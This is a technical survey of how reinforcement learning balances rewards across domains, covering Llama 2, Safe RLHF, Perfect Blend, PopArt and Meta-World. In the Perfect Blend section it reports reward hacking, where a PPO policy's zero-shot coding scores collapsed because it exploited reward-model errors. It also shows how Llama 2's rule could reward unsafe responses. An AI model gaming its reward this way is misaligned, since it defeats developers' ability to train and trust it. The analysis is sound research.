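Meta trained two reward models for its Llama 2 chat model, one for helpfulness and one for safety. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that a single reward model would have to pick the better response and also tell adversarial prompts from safe ones.

Each model did better than the other on its own kind of data. Among pairs where annotators had judged one response significantly better, the helpfulness model agreed with them on 80.7 percent of the helpfulness pairs and the safety model on 64.6 percent. On the safety pairs, the safety model agreed with them 94.3 percent of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9 percent. Each model also trained on some data of the other kind. Helpfulness comparisons made up 10 percent of the safety model's data, and Meta found them especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe.

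During reinforcement learning with PPO, a fixed rule chose between the two scores:

R_c = R_s if the prompt has a safety tag or R_s < 0.15, and R_h otherwise

final score = whiten(logit(R_c))

R_s and R_h are the safety and helpfulness scores, each between 0 and 1. The logit, log(z/(1 − z)), maps a score z back to an unbounded scale. Whitening subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Meta found that this made training more stable and kept the reward in balance with the KL penalty.

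The rule depends heavily on the tags, which mark prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. On Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the responses that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but only 55 percent of all unsafe responses fell below it. If untagged prompts are similar, the helpfulness model would score nearly half of the unsafe responses to those prompts.

The rule can also rank responses to the same prompt using scores from different models. Suppose an untagged prompt gets an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14 and a safe but useless response with a helpfulness score of 0.05. The rule uses these scores as the rewards, so the policy learns to prefer the unsafe response.

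Whitening preserves the difference in scale between the two domains if it uses one mean and one standard deviation for the whole batch. For example, if half the batch has safety logits of 3 or −3 and the other half has helpfulness logits of 1 or −1, the shared standard deviation is about 2.24, and the whitened scores are ±1.34 and ±0.45. The safety responses still have three times the weight. Whitening each reward model's scores separately would remove the difference.

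This mismatch couldn't arise in the early versions of Llama 2's chat model, which Meta trained only by rejection sampling. That method samples several responses to a prompt and fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring one, so only how the responses to the same prompt rank matters.

### A reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm

Llama 2's rule uses one score at a time, whereas *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gave every response both a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm. Its cost model learned from comparisons of which response was more harmful, and from labels marking each response as harmful or harmless. The labels pushed the cost above zero for harmful responses and below zero for harmless ones. This fixes the constant that comparisons alone leave undetermined, so a cost of zero means the same thing on every prompt.

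Training then maximizes the average reward on the condition that the average cost stays below a limit. The policy's effective reward is

R(x,y) − λ · C(x,y)

where C is the cost and λ is a multiplier that changes during training. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once the policy is safe enough. An adaptive multiplier can compensate for a difference in units. If someone doubled all the costs and the limit, λ would settle at half its former value and the best policy would be the same.

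The researchers compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one aim but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adaptive multiplier, according to GPT-4's judgments.

Splitting the question also made the labels more consistent. Annotators agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. Consistent labels widen the gaps between scores, so the split probably changed the scale of the rewards as well as their content.

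Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent. Each round used new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts from deliberate attacks, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the separate cost model. In a closer comparison, the researchers trained a policy on overall preferences for responses from the first round. It became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than under Safe RLHF.

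However, the same multiplier applies to all prompts, and the limit applies to their average cost. If 90 percent of prompts have a cost of −1 and the other 10 percent have a cost of 9, the average is zero. A policy could therefore meet a limit of zero while remaining harmful in one small domain.

### Meta's Perfect Blend

A year after Llama 2, *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) split most of the training setup by task, not only the reward. Developers sort prompts into tasks as they collect them, or have a language model classify them. Each task gets a reward model, a set of judges and its own optimizer settings. Tasks with precise judges, such as mathematics and code, get more samples per prompt than chat and a looser limit on drift from the reference policy.

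The judges catch errors that the reward model misses. One runs programs against unit tests, another verifies mathematical answers, and others check for false refusals, factual errors or unsafe content. In the policy-gradient version of the method, a response that fails any judge for its task gets a reward of zero.

The other responses earn a calibrated reward, which compares each response y with a reference response ȳ to the same prompt:

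R(x,y) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,ȳ))

The reference can be a good answer from existing training data or one that the reference policy generated. The result estimates the probability that a person would prefer the new response to the reference.

Calibration removes an offset completely. If a chat reply scores 8 and its reference scores 7, the calibrated reward is σ(1), or 0.73. A program that scores 2 against a reference of 1 gets the same 0.73.

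Calibration only partly removes differences in scale. Two responses that score 1 above and 1 below the reference get calibrated scores of 0.73 and 0.27, a gap of 0.46. If another domain's scores are ten times as far apart, its responses get almost exactly 1 and 0, so the tenfold difference shrinks to about twofold. But if the scores are 0.1 above and below the reference in one domain and 1 above and below in the other, the calibrated gaps are 0.05 and 0.46, and most of the tenfold difference remains.

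A weak reference can also shrink the differences between rewards. Two responses that beat it by 5 and 7 points get rewards of 0.993 and 0.999, so training barely favors the better one. A domain with weak references could lose influence over training for this reason alone.

Calibration also doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a wrong solution to an arithmetic problem scored 4.75 and a correct one 4.59. In another, a program that tested for perfect cubes by looking them up in a faulty list scored 1.8, while a general solution scored 0.96. Comparing both programs with the same reference preserves this order, but the judges can reverse it by giving the faulty program zero.

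Finally, the method computes an update for each task, multiplies each update by a weight that developers choose, and adds the results. Before computing an update, it subtracts the task's average reward from each reward as a per-domain baseline, but it doesn't divide by the task's standard deviation.

### The comparison with PPO and DPO

Xu and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on five tasks: chat, instruction following, mathematics and code, user engagement, and harmful requests. For the PPO baseline, they trained one reward model on all the preference data and applied it to every prompt. The second baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from recorded preferences without a reward model. All runs started from the same model, which they had already briefly trained with DPO. The table gives percentages and shows the policy-gradient version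 of their method.

| Test | Starting model | DPO | PPO | Perfect Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat win rate (AlpacaEval 2) | 13.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 44 | 45 | 46 | 48 |
| Code, no examples (HumanEval) | 15 | 59 | 0.6 | 76 |
| Code, four examples (HumanEval) | 70 | 70 | 66 | 71 |
| Code, no examples (MBPP) | 51 | 49 | 0.2 | 63 |
| Code, four examples (MBPP) | 57 | 60 | 62 | 62 |
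| False refusals | 16.1 | 17 | 12 | 4 |
| Safety violations | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Under PPO, scores on programming problems without worked examples fell almost to zero. With four examples in the prompt, the same model did about as well as the others, so it could still program. It may have started formatting its answers in a way the tests could not use. The starting model scored 15 percent on HumanEval without examples and 70 percent with them, which also suggests that formatting matters a great deal on this test.

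The experiment can't establish that a chat style spread into code, although it looks that way. Xu and colleagues call the change reward hacking, meaning that the policy exploited errors in the reward model. The reward model might have directly rewarded the new form of answer on code prompts, in which case the habit didn't need to spread from another domain.

Perfect Blend evidently avoided the collapse because its unit tests withheld reward from programs that didn't work, rather than because of separate reward models. Chat, instruction following, mathematics and code all shared one helpfulness model, because the researchers expected these related tasks to benefit from pooled data. When they removed the judges and kept everything else, zero-shot coding scores fell sharply after about 180 training steps, much as they had under PPO.

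The method's other gains are harder to attribute because it differed from PPO in its reward models, calibration, judges and optimizer settings, and only the judges were tested separately. The lower rate of false refusals, for instance, could come from the judge that detects them. Safety violations, however, rose from 3 to 5 percent.

### Several heads and a gate

A developer can also split the reward inside one network. A language model reads the prompt and response and produces a list of numbers, its final hidden state, and each head turns that list into a score for one quality, such as correctness or verbosity. A second small network, called a gate, decides how much each quality counts:

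r(x,y) = g₁(x) · h₁(x,y) + … + g_K(x) · h_K(x,y)

Here h_k is the score from head k and g_k is its weight. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, which has 19 heads. Its developers froze the underlying language model, fitted the heads by linear regression and then trained the gate. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on software for inspecting reward models, explains that the gate takes only the prompt as input and that its 19 weights sum to one.

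In principle, such a gate can give warmth a large weight on a chat prompt and a small one on a code prompt, without anyone labeling the prompts by domain. The weights don't depend on the response, so a response can't raise its own score by changing them. Other designs lack this protection, such as *PrefMoE* (2026), which scores sequences of states and actions instead of text and whose gate uses the whole sequence to combine the expert heads.

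Weights that sum to one do not put the heads on the same scale. Suppose the gate gives correctness a weight of 0.9 on code prompts and warmth a weight of 0.1. A correct program scores 0.5 higher than a wrong one on the correctness head, but the wrong one comes with a friendlier explanation and scores 5 higher on the warmth head. The weighted gaps are 0.45 for correctness and 0.5 for warmth, so the wrong program gets the higher reward.

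The gate can also create a reward offset between domains. If one head averages 8 and another averages 2, prompts for which the gate puts 0.9 of the weight on the first head average 7.4, while prompts for which it puts 0.9 on the second average 2.6. A per-prompt baseline would remove this difference, but selecting fine-tuning data by raw score would preserve it.

A head with widely spread scores can be unreliable. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues studied safety ratings based on many separate rules and found that rules whose ratings had higher entropy (were less concentrated on a few values) tended to be worse at identifying the response people preferred. A plain sum could therefore give the most influence to some of the least reliable heads.

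Heads that share a trainable network also affect each other. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put two kinds of head on one language model and trained everything together. One head learned a single overall score from pairwise preferences. The other learned several quality ratings, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, by minimizing the squared error:

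loss = preference loss of the single score + squared error of the quality ratings

Both heads improved on RewardBench. With a 2-billion-parameter model and the smaller of two datasets, the single score's accuracy rose from 64.2 to 71.0 percent. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of the averaged quality ratings rose from 66.0 to 79.9 percent. An 8-billion-parameter version with a gate matched ArmoRM's 90.4 percent, although it was trained to rate quality on 20,000 examples and ArmoRM on about 585,000.

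The single score also worked better for training a policy. As measured by a larger reward model used as the standard, the policy's quality rose and then fell when it trained against an ordinary reward model, but kept rising when it trained against the jointly trained score. Adding the quality ratings to the reward made little further difference, so the benefit came mostly from the shared features that both heads helped to shape.

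This helps accuracy but weakens the case for using separate heads to keep tasks from affecting each other. If training one head changes the features that another head uses, a preference learned from chat data can still alter the scores for code. ArmoRM's frozen network prevents this, but its features can't adapt to either task. Two separate networks also prevent it, but Zhang and colleagues found that averaging two separately trained models did worse in one test than the single-score model alone, because the quality ratings were weak.

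### Specialists and mixed training

More recently, developers have often trained a specialist model for each domain and then trained one student model to imitate the specialists, rather than only splitting the reward. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) describes this approach as widely adopted in frontier models and cites the reports on DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the specialist for the relevant domain rates every token. A token gets a positive signal if the specialist assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and a negative one otherwise.

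Su and colleagues applied this to reward models that write a critique of two responses before choosing one. They trained 7-billion-parameter specialists for mathematics, code and safety, and compared the distilled student with a single model trained by GRPO on the mixed data. The figures below are accuracies in percent, averaged over four test sets.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
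| Before training | 73.70 | 62.93 | 59.91 |
| Three separate specialists | 86.91 | 74.05 | 76.38 |
| GRPO baseline on mathematics only | 83.87 | 68.57 | 56.25 |
| GRPO baseline on mathematics and code | 84.71 | 70.50 | 55.73 |
| GRPO baseline on all three | 81.76 | 71.75 | 75.15 |
| Distilled from all three specialists | 86.02 | 73.85 | 78.60 |

Adding safety data lowered the mixed model's mathematics score from 84.71 to 81.76, while the distilled student's score fell only from 86.99 to 86.02. The researchers attribute the mixed model's larger drop to conflicting gradients. One of their examples, a question about the best way of "destroying" an opponent in chess, shows what a conflict could look like. The mixed model preferred a refusal, while the distilled student preferred the answer with chess advice.

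A mismatch in reward scale can't explain the lower mathematics score, because a correct verdict received the same reward in every domain and GRPO normalized the rewards within each group. Domains can evidently interfere with each other even when their rewards are on the same scale.

It is less clear how much of the difference comes from interference. When trained on mathematics alone, the GRPO baseline scored only 83.87 on mathematics, about 3 points below the mathematics specialist, which was also trained only on mathematics with GRPO. Mixing domains can't explain that gap, which is as large as the loss after adding safety. Adding safety data also reduced the share of mathematics in the training mixture.

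Training on one domain sometimes helped another. On RewardBench, GRPO on mathematics alone raised code accuracy from 86.79 to 91.57 percent. But safety accuracy fell from 71.89 to 68.92 percent after training on mathematics and to 67.97 percent with code added, and it recovered only when the training mixture included safety data.

The distilled model had other advantages. Its specialists received written criteria for their domain while rating the student, which raised average accuracy by 1.70 points. Su and colleagues also corrected for length. Mathematics accounted for 63.28 percent of the tokens in the critiques, code for 21.96 percent and safety for 14.76 percent, so mathematics would have dominated an average over tokens. They multiplied each domain's signal by its target share divided by its actual share. With equal targets, the multipliers are about 0.53 for mathematics, 1.52 for code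 and 2.26 for safety.

Without this correction, accuracy fell by 3.43 points on code and 2.48 on safety, while mathematics barely changed. This is direct evidence that one domain's dominance can leave others undertrained, although the cause here was length, not reward. The correction added 1.94 points on average. The distilled model led the mixed one by about 3.3 points, and the criteria and the correction account for all of that lead if their effects simply add up.

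### Mismatched scales, wrong labels and shared weights

Splitting the reward can make a scale mismatch worse. Two separate networks can have unrelated units, whereas a single network at least has to fit all its comparisons with one set of weights. If a developer chose from the newer reward models in Fein and colleagues' audit, using the one with the widest spread of rewards for chat and the one with the narrowest for code, chat would get about seven times the weight of code unless the algorithm rescaled each domain separately.

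Errors in the domain labels still let behaviors spread between domains. Suppose the chat scorer adds 2 points for warmth, the code scorer ignores warmth, and 5 percent of code prompts are mislabeled as chat. If the policy can't recognize the mislabeled prompts, warmth earns it an average of 0.1 points per code prompt, and no penalty offsets this. Some prompts also belong to two domains, such as a request for code that could be used in an attack. Su and colleagues acknowledge that sending such a prompt to one specialist may neglect the other's criteria. Their student model needs no domain label after training, but it also learns its teachers' mistakes.

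The policy uses the same weights for every task, so warmth learned in other tasks can spread to code reviews even when the labels are perfect. A code scorer that gives warmth no weight can't prevent this. It has to be trained on warm and plain versions of the same review to score the plain one higher. In experiments on game-playing agents, separate value heads alone did not help.

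## One agent trained on many games or robot tasks

Some of the clearest evidence that one domain can dominate training comes from video games. Researchers often train agents on 57 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, and use changes in the score as rewards. A point in Pong is worth 1 or −1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*).

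Agents learn from the return, the sum of all later rewards, with distant rewards reduced by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. The return depends on how often a game gives rewards and how large they are, and it grows as the agent improves. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), the average return during training passed 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never rose above 15 in Bowling.

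In a typical agent, these differences affect both the actor (the policy) and the critic (a value network that predicts the return and supplies the baseline). The actor's updates grow in proportion to the returns, but the critic is more sensitive. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that when a network learns by minimizing squared error, the updates to its lower layers grow with the square of the targets, because both the errors and the top layer's weights grow with the targets. Returns ten times as large therefore make the lower layers' updates a hundred times as large.

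### What clipping changes

DQN, an agent from 2015, avoided the problem by clipping every reward to lie between −1 and 1. Its developers trained a separate network for each game but wanted the same settings to work for all of them. With clipped rewards, the agent in effect maximizes how often it scores instead of how many points it earns. Clipping changes nothing in Pong, but in Ms. Pac-Man it makes a ghost worth the same as a pellet, which normally earns 25 points. A route with ten pellets then looks ten times as good as a 1,600-point ghost.

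In Ms. Pac-Man, van Hasselt and colleagues found that an agent trained with clipped rewards was indifferent between ghosts and pellets, while one trained on the original rewards with their normalization method hunted ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the agent with original rewards rushed to shoot the mothership and advance a level, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved. The clipped agent's strategy was safer and scored more in the long run, but neither agent could take that into account because both looked only a dozen or so seconds ahead. Clipping works well on many Atari games because scoring often usually leads to a high total. But it makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve, according to *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021).

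Clipping rewards doesn't fully equalize the games either. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to a return of about 100, while a single reward of 1 gives a return of at most 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the typical gradient size in each of the 57 games. For 95 percent of the games, the sizes spanned more than six orders of magnitude with the original rewards, almost four with clipping, and less than two with their own method.

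### PopArt step by step

That method is PopArt, short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The 2016 version handled one game at a time. Hessel and colleagues extended it to a single agent that plays all 57 games, with separate statistics for each game i. Whenever the agent observes a return G in that game, PopArt updates a running mean μ and a running mean of squares ν, and computes the standard deviation σ from them:

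μ_i ← (1 − β) · μ_i + β · G

ν_i ← (1 − β) · ν_i + β · G²

σ_i = √(ν_i − μ_i²)

Hessel and colleagues set β to 0.0003, so the statistics mostly reflect the last few thousand stretches of play in that game.

The critic has one output n_i(s) for each game, which predicts the normalized return from state s. To recover a prediction in the game's own points, PopArt reverses the normalization:

v_i(s) = σ_i · n_i(s) + μ_i

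The actor and the critic both learn from the same normalized error:

error = (G − μ_i)/σ_i − n_i(s)

critic update ∝ error · ∇n_i(s)

actor update ∝ error · ∇log π(a|s)

Substituting the formula for v_i(s) shows that the error equals (G − v_i(s))/σ_i. The mean cancels, leaving the ordinary advantage divided by the game's standard deviation, which removes the difference in scale between games. Games can still have unequal influence, because σ_i measures how much returns vary over a whole game, not how much they depend on the next action.

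The last step protects what the critic has already learned. Each time μ_i and σ_i change, the same output n_i(s) would suddenly stand for a different number of points. PopArt therefore adjusts the weights w_i and bias b_i of the critic's last layer, where a prime marks a new value:

w_i′ = (σ_i/σ_i′) · w_i

b_i′ = (σ_i · b_i + μ_i − μ_i′)/σ_i′

Suppose the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 1, and the critic predicts a return of 120 points, so its normalized output is also 120. The mean then moves to 100 and the standard deviation to 50. The correction changes the normalized output to (120 − 100)/50 = 0.4, so the prediction in points is still 50 × 0.4 + 100 = 120. Without the correction, the output of 120 would give a prediction of 50 × 120 + 100 = 6,100 points.

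Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the correction on a simple problem, converting binary numbers into ordinary ones. Most targets were below 1,024, but every thousandth was 65,535. Normalization without the correction sped up learning, but each large target disrupted the network's predictions for the small ones. PopArt did much better because it left those predictions unchanged.

### The results on 57 games

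Hessel and colleagues added PopArt to IMPALA, an actor-critic agent that learns from many games in parallel. The policy received no label for the game and had to recognize it from the screen. The table gives the median score across the 57 games, with random play at 0 percent and a human player at 100 percent.

| Rewards in training | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 59.7% | 110.7% |
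| Original | 0.3% | 107.0% |

With the original rewards, IMPALA without PopArt learned nothing on at least half of the games. A poorly chosen learning rate probably doesn't explain this, because the researchers ran 24 copies of each agent in parallel and tuned the learning rate during training. PopArt also raised the average score from 60.6 to 73.5 percent on 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments that have much more in common with each other than the Atari games do.

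A median near zero could mean that a few games dominated training, or that large rewards made training unstable on every game. *ARROW* (2026) supports the first explanation. It reports that when one policy learns games with very different rewards, the games with the highest returns dominate the updates and the others have almost no effect on the policy. *ARROW* therefore multiplies each game's rewards by a fixed factor, from 0.001 for Crazy Climber to 1 for Boxing, because performance on games with small rewards had suffered without this scaling.

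PopArt gives the critic a separate output for each game, so the extra outputs could have caused the improvement. To check, Hessel and colleagues trained an agent with separate value heads but no rescaling. It did slightly worse than the original single-head agent, whether or not they clipped the rewards, so the improvement came from the rescaling. Separate heads let the critic predict each game separately, but without rescaling, the errors that reach the shared layers and the actor are still measured in each game's own points.

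Schaul and colleagues found much the same when a network had to learn several values for a single game. They gave it ten heads, which predicted clipped and original rewards under five discount factors. Without rescaling, the network did about as well as one with a single head. Dividing each head's errors by an estimate of their typical size greatly improved its performance. Rescaling made no meaningful difference to a network with only one head, mainly because the Adam optimizer already adapts to the overall size of the gradients. Adam can't compensate when one head's errors are much larger than another's. The researchers ran each game only once, but the gain appeared under several ways of averaging the scores.

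Running statistics can also make training unstable. The score counter in Asterix resets when it reaches a million, which gives the agent a reward of −1,000,000. Schaul and colleagues found that PopArt adapted so quickly to these resets that the agent's performance collapsed repeatedly. Their own method, which uses statistics from all the data the agent has seen, remained stable.

### When separate heads do help

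Separate value heads can help a lot when reward scales are similar but average returns differ. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, studied agents that play many levels of one game. A critic that can't distinguish two levels learns to predict the average of their returns, which is too low for the easy level and too high for the hard one.

In one of their examples, the better of two actions earns 1 on the easy level and 0.2 on the hard level, while the worse action earns 0.9 and 0. As the policy improves, the critic's prediction approaches 0.6. The worse action on the easy level then has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3, and the better action on the hard level has an advantage of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. Training therefore reinforces the worse action on the easy level and discourages the better one on the hard level, just as a shared batch mean did in the earlier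 example of chat and code.

These errors average out in the expected update. Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simple model where one action is best on every level, training reaches the same optimal policy whether or not the levels share a baseline, but with a shared baseline the policy repeatedly gets worse along the way.

The steps backward hurt performance a lot in practice. The researchers trained agents on 200 levels each of 16 games in Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and tested them on new levels. Giving each training level its own value head raised the normalized return by 40.8 percent. Adding PopArt to the separate heads did not help further, as the gain with both was 33.3 percent. On a walking task with varied terrain, separate heads raised the return from 90.7 to 190.4, and making the shared critic five times as large did not produce the same improvement.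 In a pole-balancing task with two levels, separate heads helped when gravity differed between the levels but not when it was the same.

The contrast with the Atari control makes sense because Atari games look different from one another, so a shared critic can recognize each game and predict its average return without a separate head. The games still differ in reward scale, which separate heads don't correct. The levels of one Procgen game look alike and have similar reward scales, so the main problem there is the offset in average return between levels, which separate heads remove.

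Of the game experiments, this one comes closest to showing how behavior could spread between domains, because levels with high rewards reinforce poor actions in a policy that all levels share. But Liu and colleagues measured returns and advantages, and didn't test whether particular habits from easy levels appeared on hard ones. The mismatch, like any offset, also doesn't favor a particular style of behavior.

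### Robot tasks under an old and a new reward

Meta-World is a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or moving an object to a target. Its developers later replaced the original reward functions without clearly documenting the change. For picking up and placing an object, the old reward reached about 1,200 per step, while the new one reached at most 10. The new rewards also gave more similar returns across tasks.

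In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) trained the same methods under both rewards. The table gives success rates in percent for three network designs that share parameters between tasks in different ways.

| Method | 10 tasks, old reward | 10 tasks, new reward | 50 tasks, old reward | 50 tasks, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4 | 84.9 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
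| PaCo | 26.2 | 73.6 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | 61.4 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

Every method did better under the new reward. The undocumented change had also misled researchers about which methods were best. In an earlier comparison on ten tasks, MOORE scored 88.7 percent and Soft Modularization 71.8 percent, but MOORE was trained with the new reward and Soft Modularization with the old one. The two perform about equally well when both use the new reward.

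The gains can't all be due to scale, because the two rewards also differ in design. The developers adapted the old rewards from one for picking and placing by removing the steps that other tasks did not need. On some tasks, a policy that maximized the old reward would still not have succeeded often. The developers wrote the new rewards largely from scratch and refined them until PPO could learn most of the tasks. Some of the improvement would therefore probably appear even if each task had its own agent. A cleaner test of scale would keep the new rewards and multiply each task's reward by a different constant.

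The result was different for meta-learning, which trains an agent on some tasks so that it can adapt quickly to new ones. McLean and colleagues tested MAML, which learns starting parameters that can be adapted with a little further training, and RL², whose policy takes past actions and rewards as input. MAML did equally well under both rewards. RL² matched it under the new reward but did much worse under the old one, probably because the rewards were fed to its policy unscaled.

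McLean and colleagues suggest that MAML coped because of its baseline. The other methods learn their value functions by gradient descent, which large targets can disrupt. The meta-learning methods instead fit a linear function directly to the latest returns at each step, which keeps the advantages small. This is plausible, but MAML also used TRPO, which limits how far the policy can move in each update. That limit would cancel an increase in scale common to all tasks, whatever the baseline.

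### Imbalance in the critic

More recent work on the same robot tasks also suggests that the imbalance between tasks is mostly in the critic. In *TOPPO*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on ten Meta-World tasks and measured each task's gradient separately. They normalized the advantages within each task, so the largest actor gradient was typically only about 4 times the smallest. But the largest critic gradient was about 497 times the smallest, because the critic still had to predict unnormalized returns.

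An imbalance in the critic can harm the actor even when the actor's own gradients are balanced. Easy tasks improve first and produce large critic gradients, so the critic's shared layers come to serve those tasks. Its predictions for the hard tasks are then poor, which distorts their advantages. The policy improves slowly on those tasks and collects less useful data, and the critic falls further behind. Normalizing advantages by task is therefore not enough when the tasks share a learned critic. (GRPO has no critic, so language models trained with it avoid this problem.)

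PopArt removed most of the imbalance. Early in training, the ratio between the largest and smallest critic gradients was 9,864 without it and 27 with it. The full TOPPO method also normalizes the activations inside the critic, reweights the critic gradients and projects the actor gradients. TOPPO reached an average success rate of 90.9 percent on 50 tasks. On the ten tasks where each agent did worst, TOPPO succeeded 56.5 percent of the time and plain PPO 6.6 percent.

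Wizwand's *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning on Meta-World MT50 V1 (final-checkpoint)* (2026), an automatically compiled table of results, includes a PPO agent with the normalized activations, both with and without PopArt. On 50 tasks with the old reward, adding PopArt raised the success rate from 64.3 to 76.5 percent. On ten tasks with the new reward, it raised the rate only from 96.2 to 96.8 percent, according to Wizwand's *Multi-task Reinforcement Learning on Meta-World MT10 V2* (2026). These results are consistent with PopArt helping most when reward scales differ, but the number of tasks also changed, and the agent on ten tasks had little room to improve.

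### Gradient projection

Tasks can also interfere because their gradients point in opposing directions. Gradient projection, or PCGrad, deals with this conflict. If the gradients g_A and g_B of two tasks have a negative dot product, it removes from g_A the part that opposes g_B:

g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) · g_B

It does the same to g_B and adds the results.

If g_A is (1, 0) and g_B is (−1, 1), their plain sum is (0, 1), which makes no progress on task A. Projection changes g_A to (0.5, 0.5) and g_B to (0, 1), for a sum of (0.5, 1.5). If we measure progress by the dot product with each original gradient, progress on A rises from 0 to 0.5 and progress on B stays at 1.

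If task B's rewards are ten times as large, g_B becomes (−10, 10). The plain sum is then (−9, 10), which seriously harms task A. With projection, the sum is (0.5, 10.5), which no longer harms task A, but task B still supplies nearly all of the update. Projection also does nothing about a habit that task A's rewards neither encourage nor discourage, because such a habit produces no conflict.

Evidence that projection helps in practice is mixed. McLean and colleagues tried to reproduce its published success rates of 90 percent on ten tasks and 70 percent on 50, but got 70.5 and 45.8 percent with the old reward. They think the original study used a version of Meta-World that is no longer available. In Wizwand's tables, adding projection as the last part of TOPPO raised the success rate by only 0.3 points on 50 tasks with the old reward, and by 2.4 points on ten tasks with the new one.

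Larger networks may need gradient projection less. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on groups of tasks drawn from 283 control problems and games. Gradients conflicted less often as the networks grew, and these agents outperformed ones that used projection.

### Losses that depend less on scale

Nauman and colleagues also divided each task's rewards by the highest return so far on that task, then trained the critic to classify returns into fixed ranges instead of predicting a number. With squared error, the gradient grows in proportion to the prediction error, whereas with classification, the gradient at the output is bounded because it depends on the difference between two sets of probabilities. This approach balanced the tasks better than squared error with normalized returns did. Giving the network a learned code for each task also worked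 better than using separate heads.

Normalizing by task requires knowing which task each piece of data came from. *AMAGO-2* (2024) avoids this requirement by making the training losses less sensitive to scale. It trains the critic by classification and the actor by imitating a filtered selection of past actions. These changes significantly improved results on several sets of tasks, including Atari games and Meta-World, without using task labels. This approach could help developers of language models when their prompts are hard to sort into domains.

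Other methods adjust the balance during training. *ARS* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2025) rescales each task's rewards according to its history and periodically resets the network. This combination did well on the harder Meta-World tasks. *Outcome-Balanced PPO and Policy-Induced Flow Rectification for Flow-Based VLA Policies* (2026) gives more weight to actions that turn out well in robot tasks with low success rates. It addresses an imbalance that remains even if every task gives the same reward for success, because an agent that rarely succeeds at a task has few successes to learn from.

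### Neglect and spread look the same in the scores

The experiments on games and robots are strong evidence that large differences in reward scale let some tasks dominate, and that normalizing each task separately helps. They provide much less evidence about whether behavior spreads between tasks, because their main results are scores, success rates and gradient sizes. None of these studies measured whether behavior from high-reward games appeared in other games.

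Low scores can't show whether an agent carried behavior over from one game to another. An agent that learned nothing about Bowling would score badly whether it acted at random or played as if Bowling were a game with larger rewards. The changes in Ms. Pac-Man and Time Pilot show that how rewards are processed affects how an agent plays, but each of those agents played only one game.

Tasks in these experiments share useful skills. Nauman and colleagues trained agents on three, six or nine walking tasks for a simulated humanoid, and agents trained on more tasks performed better on the three tasks they all shared. But the researchers normalized the rewards in every case, so the results don't show whether larger rewards would have made a task's skills or habits spread further.

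Atari would suit a direct test of whether reward scale affects the spread of behaviors between games, since one policy can use the same set of actions in every game. Researchers could vary the reward scale of a game that favors constant firing and count how often the agent fires in games where firing achieves nothing.

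## Language models trained on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks together

Reward scales rarely differ much between reasoning tasks for language models, whereas Atari games can differ a thousandfold in the points they award. A program checks each answer and usually gives 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, whether the task is an equation, a coding problem or a logic puzzle. If domains rewarded this way still interfere with each other or differ in influence, the cause must be something other than the units of the reward.

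### How pass rates change the weight of a prompt

Subtracting each prompt's mean reward removes any offset between domains, but the advantages still depend on how often the model succeeds. Suppose half of a batch is mathematics problems that the model solves 50 percent of the time, and the other half is programming problems that it solves 10 percent of the time. The rewards in the batch then have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.46. The table shows the advantages that three methods compute from these rewards. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

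| Method | Mathematics, correct | Mathematics, wrong | Code, correct | Code, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the prompt's mean (Dr. GRPO) | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.90 | −0.10 |
| Also divide by the prompt's standard deviation (GRPO) | +1.00 | −1.00 | +3.00 | −0.33 |
| Use the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch | +1.53 | −0.65 | +1.53 | −0.65 |

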